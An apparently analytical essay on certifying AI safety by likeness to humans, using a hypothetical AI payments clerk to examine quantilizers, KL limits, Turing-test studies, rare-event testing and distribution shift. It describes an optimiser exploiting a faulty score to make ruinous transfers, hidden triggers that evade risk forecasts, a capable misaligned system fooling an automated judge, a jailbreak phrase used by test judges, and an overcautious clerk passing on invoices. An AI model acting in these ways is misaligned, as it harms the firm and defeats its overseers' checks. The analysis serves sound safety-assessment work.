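An overcautious AI clerk can satisfy the likelihood-ratio bound despite a large total variation distance from human clerks. Suppose that, out of 100 invoices from new suppliers, it pays 35, phones the supplier for about 15 and passes 50 to the manager. Humans pass on 5, so the ratio for that action is 10, and the other two ratios are below 1. The total variation distance is 0.45, and anyone would notice the difference within an hour. But if the AI clerk also keeps ruinous transfers within ten times the human rate, it is far safer than one whose distance is 0.01 but comes entirely from disastrous actions.

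The bound also rules out harmless acts that no human would perform. If the AI clerk sometimes ends an email with a phrase that no human clerk would ever use, the ratio is infinite and no value of c is large enough. A sensible certificate would therefore apply the ratio only to a list of bad events. The assessor would then have to know that the list is complete, whereas a bound on every action needs no list.

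### Optimising within a limit

An AI clerk trained only to imitate has no particular reason to use its whole allowance on the worst possible act, but one trained further by reinforcement learning could have one. Developers often add this kind of training, in which a system learns to choose whatever earns the highest score. Because the score may be wrong, they may also limit how far the system's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, can move from a base policy such as that of a human imitator. At the payments firm, for example, the owners might reward the AI clerk for the value of the debts it settles. If their accounting software counts any large outgoing transfer as a settled debt, a ruinous transfer would earn the highest score.

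Cohen and colleagues prove that if the limit is on total variation distance, the policy with the highest expected score within that limit chooses an action more often than the base policy does only if that action has the highest achievable expected score. This holds even if the base policy is the trusted human policy itself rather than an imitation of it.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the system had moved some probability to the second-best action. Moving a little of that probability to the best action instead would raise the expected score without increasing the total variation distance, which depends only on how much probability has moved. So the original policy wasn't the highest-scoring one within the limit.

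Cohen and colleagues apply the limit to whole sequences of actions. If the firm set it at 0.01 for a day's work, the optimal AI clerk would behave like the staff about 99 days in 100 and maximise its score on the other. With the faulty accounting software, that means a ruinous transfer every few months. The theorem assumes perfect optimisation, which real training doesn't achieve, and the firm would welcome the extra actions if the score were correct. But the limit is supposed to protect the firm when the score is incorrect, and total variation distance doesn't provide that protection.

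A limit on KL(AI‖human) works better, because the system can't move any probability to an act that is impossible under the base policy. The version that Cohen and colleagues use also holds for the worst series of observations the system could encounter. It still averages over the system's own actions, so the size of the limit matters. In their experiments with a language model, they allowed 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation. By the two-outcome formula, 10 nats can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to about 52%. With 20.7 nats, the natural logarithm of a billion, the event could be certain. These figures all compare the system with the base policy. If that policy is a learned imitator, the limit raises further problems in situations missing from its training data.

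### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a system that pursues a score under a built-in likelihood-ratio bound. As MIRI's *New paper* describes, it starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, then picks one at random from the best fraction q, keeping the base distribution's proportions within that fraction.

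In the earlier example of a clerk with a new supplier's invoice, suppose the firm's score ranks phoning the supplier highest, passing the invoice to a manager second and paying it last. With q = 0.3, the best fraction consists of phoning (25%) and passing it on (5%), so the quantilizer never pays. It phones with probability 25/30, or 83%, and passes the invoice on with probability 5/30, or 17%. Both actions are 1/q, or about 3.3, times as likely as they were for the human clerk.

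The same is true for any base distribution. Actions in the top fraction q become at most 1/q times as probable and the rest drop to zero, so a quantilizer satisfies the likelihood-ratio bound with c = 1/q. Its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, for any cost that is never negative, including costs that nobody thought to put into the score. MIRI gives the example of a quantilizer that picks from the top 10%, whose expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1%, whose expected cost is at most 100 times as much. If a ruinous transfer has a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of a ruinous transfer. If that probability is one in a billion for human clerks and q = 0.1, the limit for the quantilizer is one in 100 million. The quantilizer would reach this limit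 if the faulty accounting software ranked every ruinous transfer in the top tenth.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under these conditions. If a system makes some action more than 1/q times as probable as people do, an unforeseen cost might fall entirely on that action, and the system's expected cost would then exceed 1/q times the human cost. Guaranteeing that bound for every possible unforeseen cost therefore requires capping each action's probability at 1/q times its human probability. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score within this cap by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

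The bound also covers attempts to get around it. MIRI discusses the worry that a system that only needs a fairly good score might get it by building a second system that maximises the score without restraint. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 will hand its work over to a program of its own making at most ten times as often as human clerks do, so if clerks hardly ever do this, the quantilizer will rarely do it either.

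All of this depends on the base distribution being safe. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post that expands on Taylor's paper, we would have to be able to draw from the distribution many times without ever getting a bad action, and nobody knows how to write down such a distribution. The natural substitute is a model trained on human actions. The post suggests asking a language model for a good person's plan, but notes that the model may instead give the plan of someone who only thinks he is good.

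The imitator's own errors are a greater danger for the payments firm. An imitator whose KL(human‖AI) is 0.1 nats may assign 9.5% probability to a transfer that no human clerk would send. If the score ranks that transfer highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that uses this imitator as its base distribution will choose it 95% of the time. The 1/q bound still holds, but relative to the imitator, not the clerks.

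*Quantilizers and Generative Models* also questions whether the method gains enough to justify the risk. Each time the firm halves q, it doubles the permitted probability of a disaster and only narrows its choice to the better half of the actions it was already choosing from. Picking the best of n attempts involves a similar tradeoff, since it makes any action at most n times as probable. A commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour, in tasks where slightly better than human is good enough. That seems right, but it doesn't help this firm. Its clerks already cause disasters as often as the owners can accept, so q would have to be 1, which would make the quantilizer an imitator. If the clerks caused only one disaster in 100 billion actions, the firm could use q = 0.01.

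Another commenter objects that the guarantee disappears if the hidden harm from an action has no upper limit. This matters less for a certificate about one defined event, because the calculation counts the harm as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It would matter to an owner who wanted to limit the expected financial loss but couldn't put an upper limit on the worst case.

### How a small ratio grows over many actions

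The quantilizer's bound, like every likelihood-ratio bound, also loosens as decisions accumulate. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make the same kind of decision repeatedly. If a system picks from the top 10% at every step, a sequence of two actions can be 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, and a sequence of nine can be a billion times as likely. A disaster that depends on all nine actions could therefore become certain, even if humans would cause it only one time in a billion.

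Much smaller ratios grow in the same way. Suppose that human clerks stop to check about one invoice in 101 before paying it, at random, and the AI clerk never checks. For any one invoice, the AI clerk is only 1.01 times as likely as a person to pay without checking. The total variation distance for one invoice is just under 0.01. But a human clerk would get through 1,000 invoices without a single check only once in about 21,000 attempts, while the AI clerk does so every time:

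1.01^1000 ≈ 21,000

A fraudster might split a ruinous sum into 1,000 small invoices, any one of which would give him away if a clerk looked at it properly. The AI clerk is 21,000 times as likely as a person to pay them all. If the fraud would succeed against human clerks once in a billion attempts, it could succeed against the AI clerk about once in 48,000. The total variation distance is below 0.01 for each invoice but more than 0.9999 over the whole series.

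The ratio multiplies across actions only for disasters that depend on a pattern of many actions, such as slow theft or a gradual loss of caution. It doesn't multiply when a single action is enough to ruin the firm. If, in every situation, the AI clerk is at most 1.01 times as likely as people to take that action, then its risk over 1,000 actions is at most about 1,010 times the human rate for one action. That is hardly more than a human clerk's risk over the same 1,000 actions, provided the AI clerk doesn't steer itself into situations where people make more mistakes.

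This is another reason for the certificate to cover a whole period of work. To keep the ratio for a million actions within 10 by limiting each action separately, the assessor would need a limit of about 1.0000023 per action. Cohen and colleagues similarly advise developers to watch the total KL divergence over a conversation, not the average per token (the short piece of text a language model produces at each step). KL divergence adds up over a sequence instead of multiplying, so a divergence of just 0.01 nats per action comes to 10 nats over 1,000 actions.

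A quantilizer could likewise rank complete plans for the day and choose one at random from the best tenth. The ratio would be 10 for the whole day, no matter how many actions the plan contained. But the system could do no better than a clerk's best day in ten.

### Human judges as a measure

Instead of calculating a distance, an assessor could ask people whether they can tell the AI clerk from a human one. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of this kind in 1950, and it has an exact connection with total variation distance. Say that a judge sees some behaviour that is equally likely to come from a person or from the AI system. The best possible judge knows both distributions and answers "AI" whenever the behaviour is more probable under the AI system. This judge is right with probability:

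1/2 + d/2

With d = 0.01, the best possible judge is right 50.5% of the time. Yet the same distance allows 10,000 ruinous transfers in a million actions. So a system that even the best judge can barely distinguish from a human may still be far too dangerous for the payments firm.

Real judges are worse than the best possible one, so their results give only a lower bound on d. In an early version of the test, Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had people talk for five minutes with either a person or a machine. The judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people for humans 67% of the time. The probability of the event "the judge says human" differs by 13 percentage points between the two, so d is at least 0.13, ignoring sampling error. The true value of d might be close to 1, since a judge who knew what to look for might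 almost always tell them apart.

The stricter form of the test has three parties. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, then had to say which was the person after at most five minutes. The researchers analysed 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages. Some systems received only minimal instructions. Others also received a persona prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

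Judges in this version see both kinds of behaviour side by side, so they can be right with probability up to 1/2 + d. This means that d is at least the difference between 50% and the share of games that the AI system wins.

| System | Share of games in which judges took it for the human | Lower limit on d, ignoring sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 0.23 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 0.06 |
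| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 0.14 |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 0.29 |

GPT-4.5's score of 73% is evidence that it differs from people. If the judges had reversed every verdict, they would have identified the real person 73% of the time. They separated GPT-4.5 from people almost as well as they separated ELIZA from people, except that they usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the person.

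Jones and Bergen argue that a machine that wins 50% of three-party games is indistinguishable from a person. This is true only for the judges who took part. LLaMa's 56% win rate combines 45% among students with 65% among Prolific participants, so an average near 50% can hide a clear difference in one group. The judges' methods mattered too. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges who said something bizarre or used a "jailbreak", such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, were the most accurate. In earlier three-party tests of older language models, judges caught the machine more than 90% of the time.

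Longer conversations didn't help judges much. Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes, which nearly tripled the number of messages. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Dolan leaves expert and trained judges to future research. Until someone tests them, nobody knows how much these results understate d, and there will always be a better judge who hasn't taken part.

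Judges can also miss differences that are clear from a simple count, as they did with the improved simulator in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*. The lengths of its opening messages had a 53% overlap with those of real customers, which is a distance of 0.47 if overlap means the shared area of the two distributions.

An assessor who still wanted to use such a test for the AI clerk would have to keep its prompt fixed, because the score depends on both the model and the prompt. Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's share of wins fell from 73% to 36%. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying that the test is increasingly a measure of humanlikeness, and Jones as calling it "a game about lying for the models". A firm that chose its AI clerk by this test would be selecting partly for skill at deception, which is undesirable in a clerk with access to the bank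 account.

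## Bounding rare catastrophic actions from a finite number of tests

An assessor can estimate how close the AI clerk is to the human clerks only from records of what people did and logs of what the AI clerk did in tests.

Suppose an engineer takes a perfect imitator of the firm's clerks and replaces one action in a million, at random, with a ruinous transfer. At a million actions a day, the firm should now expect a disaster every day, a thousand times more often than the owners can accept. The assessor tests this altered clerk on 10,000 actions. The probability that the sample includes at least one of the replaced actions is:

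1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

The chance that the sample includes an action that didn't come from the perfect imitator is about 1%. The other 99% of the time, any score calculated from the sample is the one the perfect imitator would have received, whether it comes from word counts, 67 linguistic features or the best possible human judge.

A stricter pass mark doesn't help, because any test of 10,000 actions strict enough to catch the altered clerk would also reject the perfect imitator at least about 94% of the time. At 95% confidence, the test may pass the altered clerk at most 5 times in 100. Replacing the actions changes the sample only 1% of the time, so the same test can pass the perfect imitator at most about 6 times in 100.

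The argument covers only scores calculated from the system's sampled actions. An assessor who can also see the probabilities inside the system has more information, and two recent methods use it.

### The rule of three

To find out how many clean tests would be enough, let p be the probability of a disaster in one trial and assume that the trials are independent. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA give the probability of at least one failure in n trials as 1 − (1 − p)^n. The probability of a clean record is therefore (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

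(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 10,000 clean trials, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the disaster rate is below about one in 3,300. To lower that limit to one in a billion, the payments firm needs three billion clean trials, which would take the AI clerk 3,000 days, or just over eight years. For 99% confidence, it needs 4.6 billion.

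The firm can't run this test with real money, because an AI clerk exactly at the owners' limit would cause an average of three disasters. It would have to simulate the invoices, the suppliers and the bank. If each simulated action cost a tenth of a cent, the whole test would cost $3 million, which is expensive but not impossible. Even an AI clerk ten times safer than the owners require, causing an average of one disaster in ten billion actions, would have a 26% chance of failing the test by causing at least one disaster in three billion trials.

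Even three billion clean trials would limit only the average rate of catastrophic actions over the situations in the test, whereas the certificate's behavioural bound has to hold in every situation. An AI clerk that always sends the firm's balance away when it meets one kind of invoice would have a 74% chance of a clean record if that kind made up one in ten billion of the test cases. If the assessor sorted invoices into 1,000 kinds and wanted the same limit for each, the test would need three trillion trials.

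The same arithmetic applies to road testing. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet of self-driving cars would have to travel 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it does no worse. The 56.7 million miles in Waymo's research are enough to compare serious-injury crashes, which are much more common. For any kind of crash that never happened in those miles, the upper limit on its rate would be about one per 19 million miles.

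### When nobody knows the human rate

If the certificate limits the AI clerk to c times the human rate, rather than to the owners' absolute tolerance, the assessor also needs to know the human rate, and there is even less evidence about that. The trusted clerk's 20-year record of a million clean payments puts an upper bound of three in a million on the human rate, which is 3,000 times the owners' tolerance. Lowering that bound to the owners' tolerance would take three billion clean human payments, or 20 years of work by 3,000 clerks.

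More records wouldn't necessarily limit how many times more dangerous the AI clerk could be than the human clerks. Suppose that both the human clerks and the AI clerk have completed three billion actions without a ruinous transfer. Each one's rate of ruinous transfers is then probably below one in a billion, but the ratio between the rates could be anything. If the AI clerk's rate is one in ten billion and the human clerks' is one in ten trillion, the AI clerk is 1,000 times as dangerous, but there is a 74% chance that neither record contains a ruinous transfer. Extending both records to three trillion actions without one would lower the upper limit on each rate, but the human rate could still be zero, so the ratio would still have no upper limit.

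The assessor can limit the ratio only if some people have caused disasters. Suppose the clerks caused k disasters and the AI clerk caused none in the same number of actions. If the AI clerk were really c times as dangerous, each disaster would have had a 1/(1 + c) chance of being a clerk's rather than the AI clerk's. The chance that all k were the clerks' is:

(1/(1 + c))^k

Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on c. With one human disaster, the limit is 19. This firm needs a limit below 1, which requires five human disasters. If the clerks cause one disaster in a billion payments, the assessor would need records of about five billion human payments, including five that each ruined a firm.

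This is a problem for certifying safety by likeness to people, because the safer the people are, the harder it is to show that a system is as safe as they are. An assessor who can run billions of trials would do better to count the AI clerk's disasters and compare the total with what the owners will tolerate, which requires no comparison with humans.

### Comparing whole distributions

The assessor could instead try to show that the AI clerk's behaviour as a whole has the same distribution as the human clerks'. If it did, the rate of every kind of disaster would match too, including kinds nobody had listed.

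The number of samples this takes depends on the number of possible behaviours, k, and on the smallest total variation distance, d, that the test has to detect. Even if the assessor knows the human distribution exactly, the best possible test needs a number of samples on the order of:

√k / d²

The d² appears because observed shares vary by chance. Suppose there are only two behaviours, paying and phoning, and clerks do each half the time. In n observations of the AI clerk, the share of payments typically differs from its true value by about 1/(2√n). A difference of d stands out from this variation only when n is at least roughly 1/d². That means about 10,000 observations for a distance of 0.01, and about 10^18 for a distance of one in a billion, which the AI clerk would take 2.7 billion years to produce. Counting ruinous transfers takes only three billion trials because a single one is easy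 to notice, whereas a slight change in the mix of common actions is hard to distinguish from chance.

The √k comes from counting repeated messages. Suppose messages are 100 words long, with ten equally likely choices for each word, so that people could write k = 10^100 different messages. A system writes only half of these, selected at random. Its total variation distance from people is 0.5, which is large, but a person could have written any of its messages. The system differs detectably only in repeating itself twice as often. Among n messages there are about n²/2 pairs, and two human messages are identical with probability 1/k. Repeats therefore start to appear when n is around √k, which is 10^50 messages here.

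In practice, the assessor also knows the human distribution only from samples. For very long lists of behaviours, the number of messages needed then rises to the order of k^(2/3)/d^(4/3), or about 10^67 in this example. Real messages are less varied than these imaginary ones, which lowers the number, but a day's work at the payments firm is also far longer than 100 words.

Published humanlikeness measures avoid these numbers by first reducing each text to a few features. Nieth and colleagues could compare batches of 600 texts because they turned each text into 67 counts. This is a reasonable way to study writing style, but it can't detect any difference that doesn't change the features.

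### What engineers learned from testing software

Engineers had the same difficulty earlier with computers in aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil airliners, and one a thousand times stricter for urban trains. They argue that nobody could show that a system met the airliner requirement, though they don't consider it excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

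They approach the question from the opposite direction to the rule of three, by asking what a clean record says about the future. They start from complete ignorance of the failure rate and update on the evidence. After a clean period of length t₀, the probability of getting through a further period t without failure is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A clean record therefore gives only an even chance of another clean period of the same length. The engineers would have to observe a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of a billion more. For the payments firm, 19 clean years would give a 95% chance that the 20th is clean.

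The formula allows for prior belief, so a defender of humanlikeness measures could object that the assessor isn't starting from ignorance, since a system that resembles clerks in so many ways probably also resembles them in not sending ruinous transfers. But the conclusion would then depend almost entirely on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must essentially have believed it before the test.

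A strong prior belief needs its own evidence, such as a developer's track record. If n earlier systems built by the same method all met the requirement, and the assessor began with no opinion of the method, the next one will meet it too with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new AI clerk is not safe enough. Establishing each of those ten successes would also have taken billions of clean actions. Littlewood and Strigini add that the new product must resemble the old ones, and that no convincing measure of similarity between software products exists. A humanlikeness score doesn't justify a strong prior belief either, unless someone has shown that systems with high scores have few disasters.

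Repairing faults as they appear doesn't remove the difficulty either. In test data from one command and control system, the average time between failures grew 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. Frequent faults show up first, so the remaining ones are rare. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity. If developers retrain an AI clerk after it fails a test, they face the same problem, because its earlier clean record belongs to a different system.

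Butler and Finelli consider how much time faster tests would save. Their target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need an expected 1.14 million years of testing at normal speed. If a system received only one input a month and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough. They point out that real systems with fewer inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that someone still has to check whether each answer is correct.

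The payments firm has an easier task than the aircraft engineers. The flight controller's target is about three failures per million billion inputs, some 360,000 times stricter than one in a billion. In their 2011 article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests possible. They deny ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. But they argue that as tests get longer, the main doubt shifts from the number of trials to whether the test set-up and whatever judges the results can be trusted.

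Standards bodies have mostly asked for good engineering practice instead of a demonstrated failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini criticise the airliner rules of the time for this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

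Another response is to require less of the software. If the firm's bank blocked 999 of every 1,000 ruinous transfers, the AI clerk's own rate would need to be only one in a million, which takes three million clean trials to show. This works only if the bank catches the AI clerk's mistakes as well as it catches others. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments where separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions failed together more often than expected by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A second AI system trained on the same records as the clerk might well approve the same forged invoices.

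### Forecasting from the riskiest tests

Engineers can overload a bridge to learn how it will behave under normal traffic, because stress on a bridge increases gradually. Littlewood and Strigini considered this kind of test impossible for most software, which works until an unlucky combination of inputs makes it fail. Language models have something like a gradual measure of stress, because they assign a probability to each possible answer. A model may refuse a dangerous request in every test and still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying, and an assessor may be able to measure that chance from those probabilities.

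Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. For one specific answer, they can calculate it directly from the model without waiting for the answer to appear. They do this for every query in a test set and use only the ten highest values to forecast the maximum among many more queries.

Let Q(n) be the chance of the bad answer that only one query in n reaches. The method assumes that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose −ln Q(n) is 16 for the riskiest query in 100 and 12 for the riskiest in 1,000, a factor of 3/4. The assessor would then forecast 9 for the riskiest in 10,000 and 6.75 for the riskiest in 100,000. This means the chance of the bad answer rises from one in 9 million to one in 160,000, then to one in 8,100 and one in 850. The assumption comes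 from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, and the researchers chose this form partly by analogy with other regularities in language models.

To check the forecasts, they had a language model write up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over a wider range of settings, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000, that share fell to 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were large.

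For a certificate, the dangerous forecasts are those that are too low. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test queries. But an upper limit with 95% confidence can be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues leave adding uncertainty estimates to future work.

The method partly answers the argument about the altered clerk, which could cause its one disaster in a million in two ways:

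- On every invoice, it has a one-in-a-million chance of sending the ruinous transfer. An assessor who can calculate that probability will find it on the first invoice.
- On one invoice in a million it always sends the transfer, and on the others it never does. The chance of including such an invoice in 10,000 tests is still about 1%, and the ten riskiest of the others give no hint that it exists.

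A forecast can predict the second kind of failure only if risk rises gradually across invoices, with some producing a slight chance of disaster and a few producing a larger one. A secret trigger, such as a run of digits in the invoice number, may cause disaster without raising the risk on invoices that lack it.

The distance of the extrapolation also matters. The longest forecasts in the experiments covered about a thousandfold increase, whereas going from 1,000 test invoices to a billion is a millionfold increase. In the example above, suppose the assessor wants to know how rare it is for an invoice to make a disaster more likely than not. Ten data points can't reliably distinguish a factor of 0.7 for each tenfold increase from a factor of 0.8, but 0.7 gives one invoice in about 100 billion and 0.8 gives one in several quadrillion.

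### Sampling from a version that misbehaves more often

Calculating the probability of one specific answer is quick, but a disaster can take many forms. The AI clerk could send the firm's money to any wrong account, in one payment or several, after any number of emails. Usually the only way to find the total probability is to run the system repeatedly and count the disasters, and the rule of three gives how many runs that takes.

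Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first show how much a single run can miss. They gave five fairly small language models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their safety training. For each request, they checked the one answer produced by taking the model's most probable choice at every step, and then sampled 10,000 answers.

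| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events, to estimate these probabilities with fewer samples. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity while it runs, so that harmful answers become common. They then sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of samples.

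Suppose the AI clerk sends a ruinous transfer once in a billion actions, and an unsafe version of it does so once in ten. A thousand samples from the unsafe version would contain about 100 ruinous transfers. If each were 100 million times less probable under the real clerk than under the unsafe version, its weight would be one in 100 million. The 100 weights would add up to one in a million, and dividing by the 1,000 samples would give the correct rate of one in a billion. To estimate this rate by counting ruinous transfers by the real clerk, the assessor would have needed billions of samples.

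The gain in the experiments was smaller but still useful. The estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The gain should be greater for rarer events, but that is harder to verify. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per request and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. The method also produced an estimate of five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, and checking it by ordinary sampling would require hundreds of billions of answers.

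Estimates this low also depend on the unsafe version misbehaving in the same ways as the original. If the unsafe clerk sends money to strangers, but the original's rare failure is to pay the same invoice a thousand times, the samples will contain many disasters but none of the relevant kind. Angell and colleagues can mix the original model into the unsafe one so that every answer the original might give remains possible. But a very rare answer could still be missing from a sample of 1,000, and the estimate would then be too low without looking unreliable.

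Long tasks make the estimate less reliable, because the weight for a series of actions is the product of the weights for each one. Small differences between the two versions multiply over 1,000 invoices, just as a ratio of 1.01 grew to 21,000 earlier, until a few samples determine the whole estimate. The researchers describe how to extend the method to conversations with several turns, but they tested the method only on single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first. They also needed access to the model's internal parameters, which a firm that rents its AI clerk from a developer may not have.

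Their most worrying result for an assessor is that rewording a request often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. They had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the new versions more likely to produce harmful answers. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest of the 25. An assessor who measured the AI clerk's risk on one invoice very precisely might therefore learn little about its risk on the same invoice with a differently worded covering email.

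Angell and colleagues respond by treating the wordings as a population. They used 30% of the 7,725 rephrased requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was an easy test, however, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and the random split would have put rewordings of the same request in both.

### Recognising disasters and matching real use

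All these methods need a judge to decide whether each outcome was a disaster. A person who spent ten seconds on each of three billion actions would need more than 4,000 working years, so the judge has to be a program. If it wrongly flags one in a million harmless actions, people will have about 3,000 cases to examine, which is manageable. If it misses half of all disasters at random, the upper limit on the disaster rate doubles, and the firm needs six billion clean trials to bring it back down.

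Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. In some of their experiments, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained a particular keyword, which would miss harmful answers phrased without it. Angell and colleagues used a language model as the judge and warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that such a judge doesn't detect. A program can easily check whether a payment is large and irreversible, but to check whether it went to the wrong account, the program needs a record that the invoice was forged. Testers can supply that record in a simulation because they forged the invoice themselves, but this covers only the forgeries they thought of.

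The other shared assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases be statistically representative, and that a product's reliability always means its reliability in a particular environment. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but note that real attackers may adapt to the model. For example, a fraudster who finds one kind of invoice that fools the AI clerk will send many more.

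A small mismatch between the tests and actual use weakens the bound by a limited amount, which the assessor can calculate. If no situation is more than r times as common in use as it was in the tests, the disaster rate in use is at most r times the rate in the tests. For r = 10, the payments firm could still establish its limit of one in a billion by running 30 billion clean trials instead of three billion. But if a situation that occurs in use had no chance of appearing in the tests, r is infinite, and no number of clean trials is enough.

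## Extending the result to situations nobody tested

The payments firm's suppliers may start invoicing in a currency the firm has never used, or its bank may introduce a new payment form. Fraudsters invent new tricks once clerks have learned the old ones. Each of these changes is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it.

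The behavioural bound covers every situation in scope, including new ones. Its right side is the probability that a human clerk would cause the disaster in a given situation, and new situations usually have no record from which to estimate it. The assessor can invent cases and watch how clerks handle them, but this covers only the cases somebody thinks of, and clerks may act differently when they know that no real money is at stake.

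### What an imitator does without a record

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives a simple case in which we can calculate what an imitator will do. There is a finite number of possible situations, and the imitator learns about each one separately. After training, its probability of taking an action in a given situation is:

(times the humans took that action there + 1) / (times the humans were there + number of possible actions)

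The added 1 stops an action from getting probability zero just because nobody has taken it yet. Suppose the AI clerk has four options: pay, phone the supplier, pass the invoice to a manager, or send the firm's whole balance to a stranger. In a situation missing from the records, the formula gives each option a probability of 1/4, so the AI clerk ruins the firm 25% of the time. If the records show clerks facing that situation 100 times and never sending the balance to a stranger, the probability of that transfer falls to 1 in 104. Lowering it to one in a billion would take about a billion recorded visits to that one situation.

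Real imitators are neural networks, which apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones. A network trained on thousands of invoices in euros and dollars will probably handle one in Swiss francs sensibly. But two networks can match the clerks equally well on every recorded invoice and still treat the Swiss franc invoice differently, and no score calculated from the recorded invoices can distinguish them. The guarantee in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* has the same gap, because it limits KL(human‖AI), which weights each situation by how often people reach it and so gives no weight to situations people never reach.

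### How small mistakes lead to new situations

The AI clerk can also create new situations itself. Suppose it enters a supplier's bank details wrongly. The supplier complains and resends the invoice with a late fee, and the AI clerk now faces a situation that the clerks in its records never faced. It has no examples of how to fix the problem, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast such errors can compound. Suppose that, in the situations human clerks get into, the imitator departs from what the clerk would have done with probability e per action. Over T actions, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as:

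T · (T · e) = T²e

The chance of a first mistake is at most T · e, and at most T actions can go wrong from then on, so the average number of mistakes is at most T²e. If e is one in 100,000 and mistakes don't affect later situations, the AI clerk makes an average of 0.01 mistakes in 1,000 actions. If they do, the limit on the average is 10. An AI clerk that gets everything wrong after its first mistake would average about 5, because about 1% of its series would go wrong, with about 500 mistakes in each. To keep the limit below one mistake in a day of a million actions, the firm would need e to be below one in a trillion.

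Most mistakes aren't disasters, but an assessor who knows only e can't tell whether the AI clerk will make disastrous ones in situations outside its records.

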